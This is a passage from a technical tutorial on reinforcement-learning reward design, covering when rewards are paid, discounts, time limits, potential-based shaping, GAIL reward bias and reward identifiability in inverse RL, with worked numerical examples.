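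A designer can avoid the problem by counting the rewards of both the first and last states. Russell and Norvig do this in their finite-horizon case, where the history runs from s₀ to s_N. The return is then R(s₀) + γG_enter, which ranks policies in the same order as paying on entry does.

A reward given on leaving a state is also lost when the episode ends there. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever, so a terminal state has value 0. If the goal square is the terminal state and its reward is given only for an action taken there, the agent never receives it. In Russell and Norvig's grid, the agent would still lose 0.04 per step but would get nothing at either exit. Its best policy would then be to leave by whichever exit was quicker to reach, so from the square beside the −1 exit, it would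 take that exit.

In *gridworld.py*, the code for a widely copied Berkeley teaching project, DeNero and Klein compute the reward from the square the agent leaves. So that the agent can collect the goal rewards, they give each goal square a single action, "exit", which yields the reward and leads to a separate terminal state. This reproduces Russell and Norvig's returns. With no step cost and γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the +1 square in five moves receives its reward on the sixth action, for a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If it received the reward on entering the square, the return would be 0.9⁴ = 0.66. UC Berkeley's *Project 3* (2025) warns students that discounting may make the total lower than they expected.

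One comment in this code says that Russell and Norvig pay the step reward on entering a state, but another says that their examples more or less base it on the state being left. Russell and Norvig's equations support the second comment.

### Discounts that vary from state to state

Some researchers let the discount depend on the state. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from seven axioms about preferences and derives a discount that may depend on the state and action. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a discount, lowering it whenever the agent violates a constraint.

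For a discount γ(s) that depends on the state alone, *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) applies it to the rewards that come after the agent enters s. The returns are then

$$G_{\text{enter}} = R(s_1) + \gamma(s_1)R(s_2) + \gamma(s_1)\gamma(s_2)R(s_3) + \cdots$$

$$G_{\text{leave}} = R(s_0) + \gamma(s_1)R(s_1) + \gamma(s_1)\gamma(s_2)R(s_2) + \cdots$$

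After the start state, each reward in the second line has one extra factor, the discount of its own state. Apart from the start state, paying R(s) on entry is therefore the same as paying R(s)/γ(s) on leaving. This division scales all rewards equally when γ is constant, but when γ varies, it scales up rewards more in states with a lower γ(s).

For example, an agent can visit one of two rooms for one step, after which all rewards are 0. Room A has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5, and room B has a reward of 0.8 and a discount of 0.9. If the agent receives the reward on entering, A is better, with a return of 1 compared with 0.8. If it receives the reward on leaving, the reward is multiplied by the room's discount, so B is better, with a return of 0.72 compared with 0.5.

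Another way to end an episode is to give a state a discount of 0, so that all later rewards count for nothing. The agent then loses any reward it would collect on leaving that state, and no correction can recover it, because R(s)/0 is undefined.

Discounts, like rewards, can depend on states or on transitions. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows why the choice matters with a chain of three states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and going right from the third state ends the episode and returns the agent to the first state for a new one. A discount of 0 on that transition describes the task correctly, but a discount of 0 on the first state also applies when the agent steps left into it from the second. If the agent then goes right to the end, that step left should be worth −4, for one step left and three right, but its value is −1. White proves that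 state discounts are sufficient if intermediate states are added, as in the conversions described earlier, which require just as many extra states.

White also tried both kinds of discount on a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger, with a negative reward for nearly every step. A discount of 0 on picking up the passenger split the job into two parts, and the taxi completed the delivery. When White instead applied the 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi never made the delivery. It kept leaving the pickup point and coming back, because each return cut off all future negative rewards.

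### Correcting a delayed reward

Ma and Yu's conversion delays every reward by one step and divides it by γ to compensate. Without the division, every return would be γ times its original size. For the alternating task, the best return would be 9 instead of 10, but the policies would keep their order, so a designer who only wants the policy with the highest expected return can leave the division out.

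The correction is needed when the size of the return matters. In the two-product-a-day shop of the previous section, where γ = 0.95 and the mean return is 38, the uncorrected mean would be 36.1. Under the normal approximation, the chance of exceeding 38 would fall from 50% to about 43%. A penalty on variance would also count for less relative to the mean, because the mean is multiplied by γ and the variance by γ². The correction is also needed if the designer adds new costs to the enlarged environment, because those costs would arrive on time while the converted rewards arrive late.

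Dividing the reward by γ is not enough in two cases. If the discount depends on the state, the reward for (s,a,s') must be divided by γ(s'), the discount of the state entered. If the task lasts N steps, the enlarged environment must run for N + 1 steps, or the agent never receives its last reward.

### A real ending or a time limit

Most training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task has not ended. Pardo and colleagues separate two cases. If the task really lasts T steps, the limit is part of the environment, and the state must include the time remaining. If the designer wants the agent to behave well indefinitely and uses the limit only to restart it in varied situations, the learner should not treat the limit as the end of the task.

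The difference enters through bootstrapping, in which a learner uses its own estimate of the next state's value instead of waiting for all the later rewards. After moving to s' and receiving r, it adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards a target y:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has ended}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

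If an agent stays in room 1 and earns 1 per step, the room is worth 10 with γ = 0.9. If every tenth step reaches a time limit and the learner treats that as an ending, one target in ten is just the reward of 1. The estimate v then settles at about 5.26, the solution of v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9v. When rewards are paid on leaving a state, this mistake also discards the last state's reward, which would otherwise be included in that state's estimated value.

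Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid where reaching one goal gives a reward of 50, reaching another gives 20, and each move gives −1. Episodes last three steps. A standard learner headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive in time. A learner given the time remaining headed there only when it could arrive in time, and otherwise stayed still. A learner that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the goal with reward 50, which is right if the task has no actual time limit.

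Similar effects appeared with PPO, a common learning algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded mainly for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the agent's input included the remaining time, it learned to dive forward at the end. This works well if the task ends after 300 steps, but it is useless for a robot that has to keep going. An agent trained on 200-step episodes with bootstrapping at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps.

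Mishandled time limits can also be mistaken for another fault. In another grid experiment, averaged over 30 runs, a learner that reused stored experience did much worse as its store grew. Bootstrapping at the time limit removed almost all of this effect. How often the agent runs out of time depends on its policy, so if timeouts count as endings, the environment seems to have changed since the old experience was stored.

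*Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the limit, and notes that researchers often don't document this choice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* describes such bootstrapping as standard practice for learners that reuse experience. The evidence comes from simulations, and the benefit varies. Pardo and colleagues note that ordinary agents often do reasonably well if they rarely reach the limit, if they can partly infer the time from their observations, or if γ is small. Bootstrapping also requires a good estimate of the last state's value, which the learner can't form if it seldom explores beyond that point, so they recommend varying the start states.

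### Reading an environment's code

Papers often leave these choices out, but the code has to make them. Three checks cover most of the problems:

1. Find which state the reward is computed from. A function may accept s, a and s' and use only one of them, as DeNero and Klein's does. The names r_t and R_{t+1} don't settle it. A quick test is to give a single state a reward of 1, walk the agent in and out, and see which step pays. If there are also action costs, check that they arrive when the designer intended.
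2. Follow the last step by hand. Does the final state's reward enter the total, and does the agent need an extra action to collect it? Check also what stopped the episode. In the *MDP* tutorial, a randomly chosen policy scores exactly −4 in all 1,000 runs. It can never reach an exit, so the score is just the limit of 100 steps multiplied by −0.04, and a limit of 200 would have given −8.
3. Find what the learner bootstraps from. Many programs use a single flag, "done", for both real endings and time limits, and drop the next state's value whenever it is set. At a time limit, the learner should use the value of the last state the agent reached. If the program has already reset the environment, the variable for the next state may hold the start of a new episode instead.

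## Adding shaping rewards under each signature

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may explore for a very long time before it learns anything. Behboudian, Taylor and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that learning can take hours, days or even years of training data. Designers therefore often add *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards for signs of progress. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) write in *Benchmarking Potential-Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that good shaping can make learning significantly faster, while naive shaping can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants.

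### Rewards for going in circles

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other half.

Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1. The agent can repeat this forever and collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

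The remedy is to subtract the forward bonus when the agent moves back. Klassen gives the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in this number to each step's reward. The reward for a step forward is still 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did before shaping.

Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer, where a robot rewarded for getting the ball may earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

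### Why potential shaping leaves the task unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

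The intermediate terms cancel because the agent gains γ^tΦ(s_t) on entering s_t and loses the same amount on leaving it. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the shaped reward expresses the same sets of acceptable policies and the same orderings of policies as the original. It may order N-step trajectories differently, because those stop before the last term has vanished.

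The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Without it, the shaping term is

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed term doesn't change which policies are optimal, but the remaining term can, because it rewards the agent for entering states with a high potential. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 in room 1 and 10 in room 2, the mistake adds a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room 2.

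The proof works for any potential, but some potentials are much more helpful than others. Shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s). Klassen notes that if Φ(s) is the best achievable value from s, the optimal values all become zero. The agent then only has to compare immediate rewards. In practice, a designer can use a rough estimate of that value. In one of the original experiments, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected total reward for the remaining journey. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time.

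Conversely, they prove that if a shaping term doesn't have the potential form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some dynamics and some true reward. So a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the true reward can safely add only potential shaping.

Designers usually know something about the dynamics, for example that an agent in a grid can't jump between distant squares. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends the converse to cases where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition if, whenever the agent could go from a state to either of two others, different actions can lead to them. Wiring X meets this condition.

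The converse requires the shaping to be safe for every true reward. For example, Batra's small bonus for taking the actions of a known optimal policy leaves that policy optimal, even though the bonus is generally not potential shaping.

Jenner and colleagues also give a test for whether a term has the potential form. The term must give the same discounted total on any two two-step paths with the same start and end. In wiring X, an agent can get from room 1 back to room 1 by staying twice or by going to room 2 and returning. A bonus of 3 for entering room 2 fails the test because it gives 0 for staying twice and 3 for the round trip. Shaping with a potential of 0 in room 1 and 10 in room 2 gives 0 for staying twice and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the round trip. In the two rooms, a term that passes for every such pair of paths is potential shaping.

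### What each signature can hold

The shaping term depends on s and s', so a transition reward can express it for every potential. State and state-action rewards can express it for only some potentials, and the dynamics determine which ones. Skalse and colleagues discuss this in an appendix.

In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a state-action reward can also hold every potential. If the next state is random, the designer can store only the average:

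$$\bar F(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Averaging the shaping reward over next states keeps every policy's value in the right order, but the terms no longer cancel along each trajectory. Suppose wiring X has the door that sticks one time in five, and the potentials are 0 in room 1 and 10 in room 2. With shaping on transitions, trying the door gives 9 if the agent gets through and 0 if the door sticks. With shaping on state-action pairs, it gives the average, 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, in both cases. Each later step of staying in room 2 gives 9 − 10 = −1.

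An agent that gets through at once and stays receives a total of 7.2 − 9 = −1.8 from shaping. If the door sticks once first, the total is 7.2 + 0.9 × 7.2 − 0.81 × 10 = 5.58. The mean over all outcomes is 0, so an agent that maximises expected return isn't affected. But this shaping adds risk, which matters to a risk-averse agent. Shaping on transitions adds no risk if the start state is fixed, because every trajectory's return changes by the same −Φ(s₀).

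A state-only reward is much more restrictive. Skalse and colleagues say only that the remaining potentials depend on the structure of the environment, but the exact condition follows from the formula for the average. The shaping must not depend on the action, so for each state s the expected next potential

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

must be the same for every action a. In wiring X, one action leads to room 1 and the other to room 2, so the two rooms must have the same potential. Only constants remain. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every step, so a potential of 10 in both rooms just subtracts 1 from every reward.

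Other environments allow more state-only shaping. Suppose the rooms have a light that switches on or off at every step, whatever the agent does, and the state includes the light. A potential of 10 when the light is on and 0 when it is off gives a shaping reward of 9 when the light is off and −10 when it is on. This reward depends only on the current state, and it cancels properly.

Shaping helps a learner by giving it more immediate reward, on average, for actions that lead to promising states. The condition for R(s) rules out this difference between actions, so shaping that meets the condition is also useless as guidance.

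A designer whose software accepts only R(s) can still add useful shaping by enlarging the state to include the last transition. With Q-learning, it is simpler to leave the reward alone and start the estimate for every action in state s at Φ(s) instead of 0. After the same experience, each of this learner's estimates is exactly Φ(s) higher than that of a learner that starts at 0 and receives the shaping, because every update preserves the difference. Both learners therefore rank the actions in each state the same way.

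### Shaping stored in a state-action table

As with other transition rewards, storing the shaping in R(s,a) is safe only while the dynamics stay the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once an action leads to a different state than before, the stored term is no longer potential shaping.

The two-room example shows how large the error can be. Let the true reward be 0 everywhere, so that all policies are equally good, and let γ = 0.9. The designer assigns a potential of 0 to room 1 and 10 to room 2, computes the shaping rewards in wiring X, and stores them by state and action.

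| State and action | Stored reward, from wiring X | Correct shaping in wiring Y |
|---|---|---|
| room 1, a1 | 0 | 9 |
| room 1, a2 | 9 | 0 |
| room 2, a1 | −1 | −10 |
| room 2, a2 | −10 | −1 |

In wiring X, every policy that starts in room 1 has a return of 0. An agent that moves to room 2 and stays there gets 9 for the move and then −1 at every later step, for a total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An agent that keeps switching rooms gets 9 and then −10, which is discounted to −9, so each round trip adds up to 0.

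In wiring Y, a2 keeps the agent in room 1, but the table still gives 9 for it. The agent can collect this reward at every step, for a return of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If it moves to room 2 and stays there, it gets −10 at every step after the first, for a return of −90. The potential was supposed to encourage the agent to go to room 2, but the table now encourages it to stay in room 1.

Suppose the designer also has a real task, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent begins in room 2. Moving to room 2 and staying there is worth 9 under the true reward. With the stored shaping added, it is worth 9 − 90 = −81, while staying in room 1 is worth 90.

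When the same shaping is defined on transitions, the agent gets 0 for staying in room 1 in either wiring, because the formula uses the room the agent actually ends up in. All returns from room 1 are again 0. A designer who expects the dynamics to change should therefore keep R(s,a,s'), or keep Φ separate and compute the shaping from each observed transition.

### Episodes that end

If an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^NΦ(s_N) remains and depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states that the agent can reach in one step. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with potential 0, so its shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99,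 or about 0.1, it prefers the state with a true reward of 0.

Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 solves the problem. The shaped rewards in the example are then 0 and 100, the same as the true rewards.

Setting the shaping reward for the last transition to 0 instead, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, doesn't work. It leaves γ^(N−1)Φ(s_{N−1}) uncancelled, so the agent's choice can depend on the potential of the state just before the end. With a terminal potential of 0, the last transition has a shaping reward of −Φ(s_{N−1}). For example, an agent one step from its goal, in a state with potential 9, gets a shaping reward of −9 for finishing. This cancels what the agent gained on the way, so it doesn't penalize success.

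In Klassen's line of positions, the goal has a potential of 9, but shaping still leaves the optimal policies unchanged because there is only one goal, there is no discounting, and every policy he allows eventually reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, the same potential would add 9 × 0.9^N to the return for reaching the goal in N steps, which would reward arriving earlier.

Grześ sets the potential to 0 in any state where a run stops, including when a time limit cuts the run off. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another run. Setting the potential to 0 at a time limit is right if the learner counts nothing after the cutoff, but wrong if it bootstraps there, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks that really continue. A bootstrapping learner's estimate for the last state is already lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential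 to 0 as well would subtract Φ(s_N) without first adding it.

### Adding a constant to every step

Adding 6 to every reward in the two rooms left the task unchanged because the agent acts forever. If an episode can end after N steps, adding c to each step adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. A positive c rewards long episodes, and a negative c rewards short ones. If the designer of the maze robot adds 2 to its reward of −1 per step, the robot does best by staying inside forever.

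Adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), and the trouble comes from not setting that potential to 0 at the end of the episode. Setting it to 0 changes the last step's bonus from c to c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent then gets a bonus of 1 on each earlier step and 10 on the last, for a discounted total of 10 however long the episode lasts.

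Imitation learning shows what happens without this correction. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a program called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from an expert rather than from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. Two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both implicitly give a reward of 0 after the episode ends.

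*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a first state, a second state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two moves. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the example uses rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48 for these moves and about 0 for going back to the first state. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing gets 1.06, a higher return than the expert it is supposed to imitate.

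Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that this doesn't depend on an inaccurate discriminator. Suppose the agent gets 1 for every expert action and 0 for every other. Just before finishing, it can take the last expert action for a reward of 1, or alternate forever between a non-expert action and an expert one. Alternating gives a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.618 and reaches 4.74 at γ = 0.9.

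They also tested agents in grid worlds with D fixed at 0.5, so that the reward contained no information about the expert. With log D as the reward, the agent received the same penalty on every step. In the simpler grids, it still learned to complete the task, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. Good performance in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned from the expert.

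Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by adding an absorbing state after the end of each episode and learning a reward for it too. If this reward is r_end, the last step's return also includes γ·r_end/(1 − γ). A constant added to every reward by the discriminator, including the absorbing state's, then changes the return by the same amount in short and long episodes.

However, a single absorbing state can't distinguish between the ways an episode can end. Jena and colleagues used three grids in which the agent could end the episode without completing the task, for example by touching lava or opening the wrong door. On these grids, both log D and their version of the absorbing-state method led to worse policies than their own reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. These results are averages over only three random seeds.

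Fu and colleagues' method uses the same formula, and Kostrikov and colleagues criticise its use in a different kind of task, where the agent has to survive. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early. Allowing both positive and negative rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that they balance. If the environment reports how an episode ended, separate absorbing states for success and failure would at least let the reward distinguish them.

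### Potentials that depend on the action

Sometimes a designer knows which action is promising, but not how promising each state is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to this case in 2003 by using a potential Φ(s,a) for each state and action. The shaping term becomes

$$\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where a' is the action that the agent takes next. No reward of the form R(s), R(s,a) or R(s,a,s') can hold this term in general, because none of them includes a'. Averaging over a' doesn't solve the problem either, because the average depends on the policy, which changes as the agent learns.

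The sum still cancels except for −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Suppose the agent starts in room 1 of wiring X with γ = 0.9, and the true reward is again 1 for each step that it begins in room 2. To encourage the agent to move to room 2, the designer sets Φ(room 1, a2) = 10 and all other potentials to 0. Moving to room 2 and staying there has a true return of 9 but a shaped return of 9 − 10 = −1. Staying in room 1 forever still returns 0, so the shaped reward wrongly ranks it above moving to room 2.

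Shaping lowers the value of each action by its potential Φ(s,a), so the agent can correct for this by adding Φ(s,a) back before comparing actions. For the two behaviours in the example, this gives their true returns, −1 + 10 = 9 and 0 + 0 = 0.

Another option is to wait until a' is known. The designer adds the last state and action to the state, then gives the shaping reward one step late and divides it by γ. In the enlarged environment, a state-action reward can hold the result:

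$$\Phi(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

At the first step there is no previous action, so the shaping reward is Φ(s₀,a₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discounted shaping rewards sum to 0, and the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) let potentials over state-action pairs change during learning, so that a designer could turn any reward-like advice into a shaping reward. Behboudian and colleagues later found a flaw in this method and proposed an alternative.

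## Recovering a reward from behaviour in one environment

Potential shaping is convenient for designers because it never changes which policies are best. The same property makes it harder to work out an agent's reward by watching it, since an agent with the shaped reward behaves just like one with the original. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) call the observed agent the expert. Even when they know the environment and the expert's policy, many reward functions usually fit.

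How many rewards fit the observed behaviour depends on the signature the researcher assumes, because the signature fixes the set of candidates. Published answers therefore differ partly because researchers start from different sets. Ng and Russell use only R(s), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use R(s,a) in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), and Skalse and colleagues use R(s,a,s').

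Data *identify* a reward *up to* a class of changes if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when a change in that class turns one into the other. This definition assumes unlimited data, so observing the behaviour for longer can't narrow the reward down any further.

### An expert who makes mistakes

Most of the results assume an *entropy-regularised* expert, which maximises expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

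$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R_t+\lambda H(s_t)\big)\right],\qquad H(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

R_t is the reward at step t. The entropy H is largest when the expert chooses every action equally often, and λ sets how much this bonus counts. With r(s,a) for the mean reward as before, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda},\quad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\quad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

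The expert takes every action with some probability, and better actions with higher probability. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy, and V(s) is the value of state s.

For example, let the reward be 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2, in wiring X with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Both rooms offer the same choice of next room, so their values differ only by the current reward, and V(room 1) − V(room 2) = 2. Heading for room 1 is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 more than heading for room 2. The expert chooses it e^1.8 ≈ 6 times as often, or 86% of the time, from either room. (Heading for room 1 means taking a1 in room 1 and a2 in room 2.)

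A researcher can estimate these percentages by counting the expert's choices in a long record. The results below also assume that the researcher knows the dynamics, γ and λ. If λ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, because an expert with λ = 2 and rewards of 2 and −2 would behave the same way as this one.

### Transition rewards

Suppose again that the door out of room 1 sticks one time in five. One expert gets a reward of 1 for getting through and −2 when the door sticks. A second gets 0.4 either way. A third gets 0 for getting through and 2 when the door sticks, so it prefers the door to stick. The mean reward for trying the door is 0.4 for all three experts, and they try it equally often.

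These rewards differ by *successor redistribution*, which changes R(s,a,s') across next states while keeping its mean for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues call it S'-redistribution. It also covers any change to the reward of an impossible transition, since that reward doesn't affect the mean.

By Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and colleagues, successor redistribution would remain even if the researcher could read the expert's action values Q directly. The formulas above show why. The researcher can compute V from Q and then find the mean reward:

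$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$$

Nothing in Q depends on how the reward varies around this mean.

The policy contains less information than Q. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that adding the same number c(s) to the values of all actions in state s leaves the expert's choices there unchanged. This number can differ between states. Adding it to the action values corresponds to adding c(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) c(s') to the mean reward, which is potential shaping with Φ = −c. Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues states that the expert's policy identifies a transition reward up to successor redistribution and potential shaping.

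The same theorem covers *Boltzmann-rational* experts, who also choose better actions more often but judge each action as if they would act optimally afterwards. In both cases, trajectories show the policy only in states the expert can reach, so they also leave rewards elsewhere undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for entropy-regularised experts with general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, rewards on events with probability zero under the expert's policy are also undetermined.

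### State-action rewards

If the reward is R(s,a), there is nothing to redistribute, and only shaping remains. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes all the candidates. Given the expert's policy, the researcher can choose any values v(s) for the states, and exactly one state-action reward produces both that policy and those values:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

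The expert heads for room 1 with 86% probability under each of the three rewards in the table below. The last column gives the potentials in rooms 1 and 2 that turn the top row's reward into each row's reward.

| The expert's reward is for | room 1, a1 | room 1, a2 | room 2, a1 | room 2, a2 | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| being in room 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| heading for room 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1, −1 |
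| switching out of room 2 but not out of room 1 | 0 | −18 | 0 | 18 | 10, −10 |

These rewards explain the expert's behaviour in quite different ways. In the top row, the expert is rewarded for where it is. In the middle row, it is rewarded only for which action it takes, and both rooms have the same value. In the bottom row, room 2 is worth 18 more than room 1 because that is where the expert can earn the reward for switching.

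Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods in effect assume that the value is the same in every state, as if the expert considered only its next reward. For this expert, that assumption gives the middle row, up to a constant. Such a method would recover a reward for certain actions even if the expert chose them to reach particular states.

With n states and k actions, a state-action reward has nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves n free numbers in the candidate rewards, one per state.

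When the next state is random, a state-action reward can still hold the shaping term of any potential, averaged over next states. Adding this average amounts to shaping followed by successor redistribution, so behaviour doesn't rule out any potential, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' theorem. With the sticking door, for instance, a researcher can't rule out the averaged shaping reward of 7.2 for trying the door, as long as the other entries of the reward change to match. An appendix by Skalse and colleagues suggests that behaviour leaves less of the reward undetermined when the next state is random, because a state-action reward can't hold most shaping terms before averaging, but Skalse and Abate correct this in their later paper.

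### The same result in economics

Economists reached this conclusion almost twenty years earlier. They use models of *dynamic discrete choice* to infer people's preferences from decisions about education, work or retirement, and then simulate the effects of new policies. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how much these models leave undetermined. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits them with showing that the undetermined part is a potential on states.

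At each step, the economists' agent receives a private random bonus for each action and takes the action whose value plus bonus is highest. Its choices look random to the researcher, who can't see the bonuses. Kang proves that if the bonuses follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, this agent and the entropy-regularised expert make every choice with the same probability, so no amount of data on their behaviour would let a researcher tell them apart.

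The economists' usual remedy is an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine is known. Kang shows that the anchor's known reward and observed probability give an equation for V alone, V gives Q, and Q gives the remaining rewards. In the two rooms, setting the reward of a1 to 0 gives the bottom row of the table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead fixes the average reward over actions in each state. Setting that average to 0 in both rooms, with equal weight on the two actions, gives the middle row.

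Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because every policy still has a reward that fits it. For the same reason, behaviour can never show that the anchor is wrong. A researcher who sets a1 to 0 for convenience gets −18 and 18 regardless of what the expert cares about.

### State-only rewards

Restricting the reward to R(s) can remove the ambiguity without an anchor. Kang restates Cao and colleagues' condition as follows. If the expert's reward depends only on the state, the policy identifies it up to an added constant if and only if constant functions are the only Φ for which

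$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

doesn't depend on the action. This is the condition that decided which potentials a state-only reward can hold. A potential that fits inside R(s) is no use to a designer as guidance, and it is also the only kind that can mislead a researcher who assumes R(s).

In wiring X, only constant potentials passed that test, so the condition holds. Cao and colleagues' own version gives the same answer by linear algebra. The researcher subtracts the table of transition probabilities for a1 from the one for a2:

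$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends a vector to zero only if all the vector's entries are equal. With more actions, the researcher subtracts one action's table from each of the others and looks for vectors that every difference sends to zero.

The log-odds of heading for room 1 are 0.9(R1 − R2). An expert who does so 86% of the time has log-odds of 1.8, so R1 − R2 = 1.8/0.9 = 2. With 100 observed choices in each room, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.2. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in the estimated policy affect the estimated reward in general.

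The condition fails if the rooms have the automatic light from the previous section. An expert who receives an extra 9 in the dark and an extra −10 in the light behaves exactly like one who receives neither, because the expert can't influence when either reward arrives.

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues give a test that needs no algebra. The test links two states whenever different actions taken from the same state lead to them. The policy identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when every state can be reached from every other by following these links. In the example with the light, the links connect only states in which the light is the same, so no chain of links joins a dark state to a lit one.

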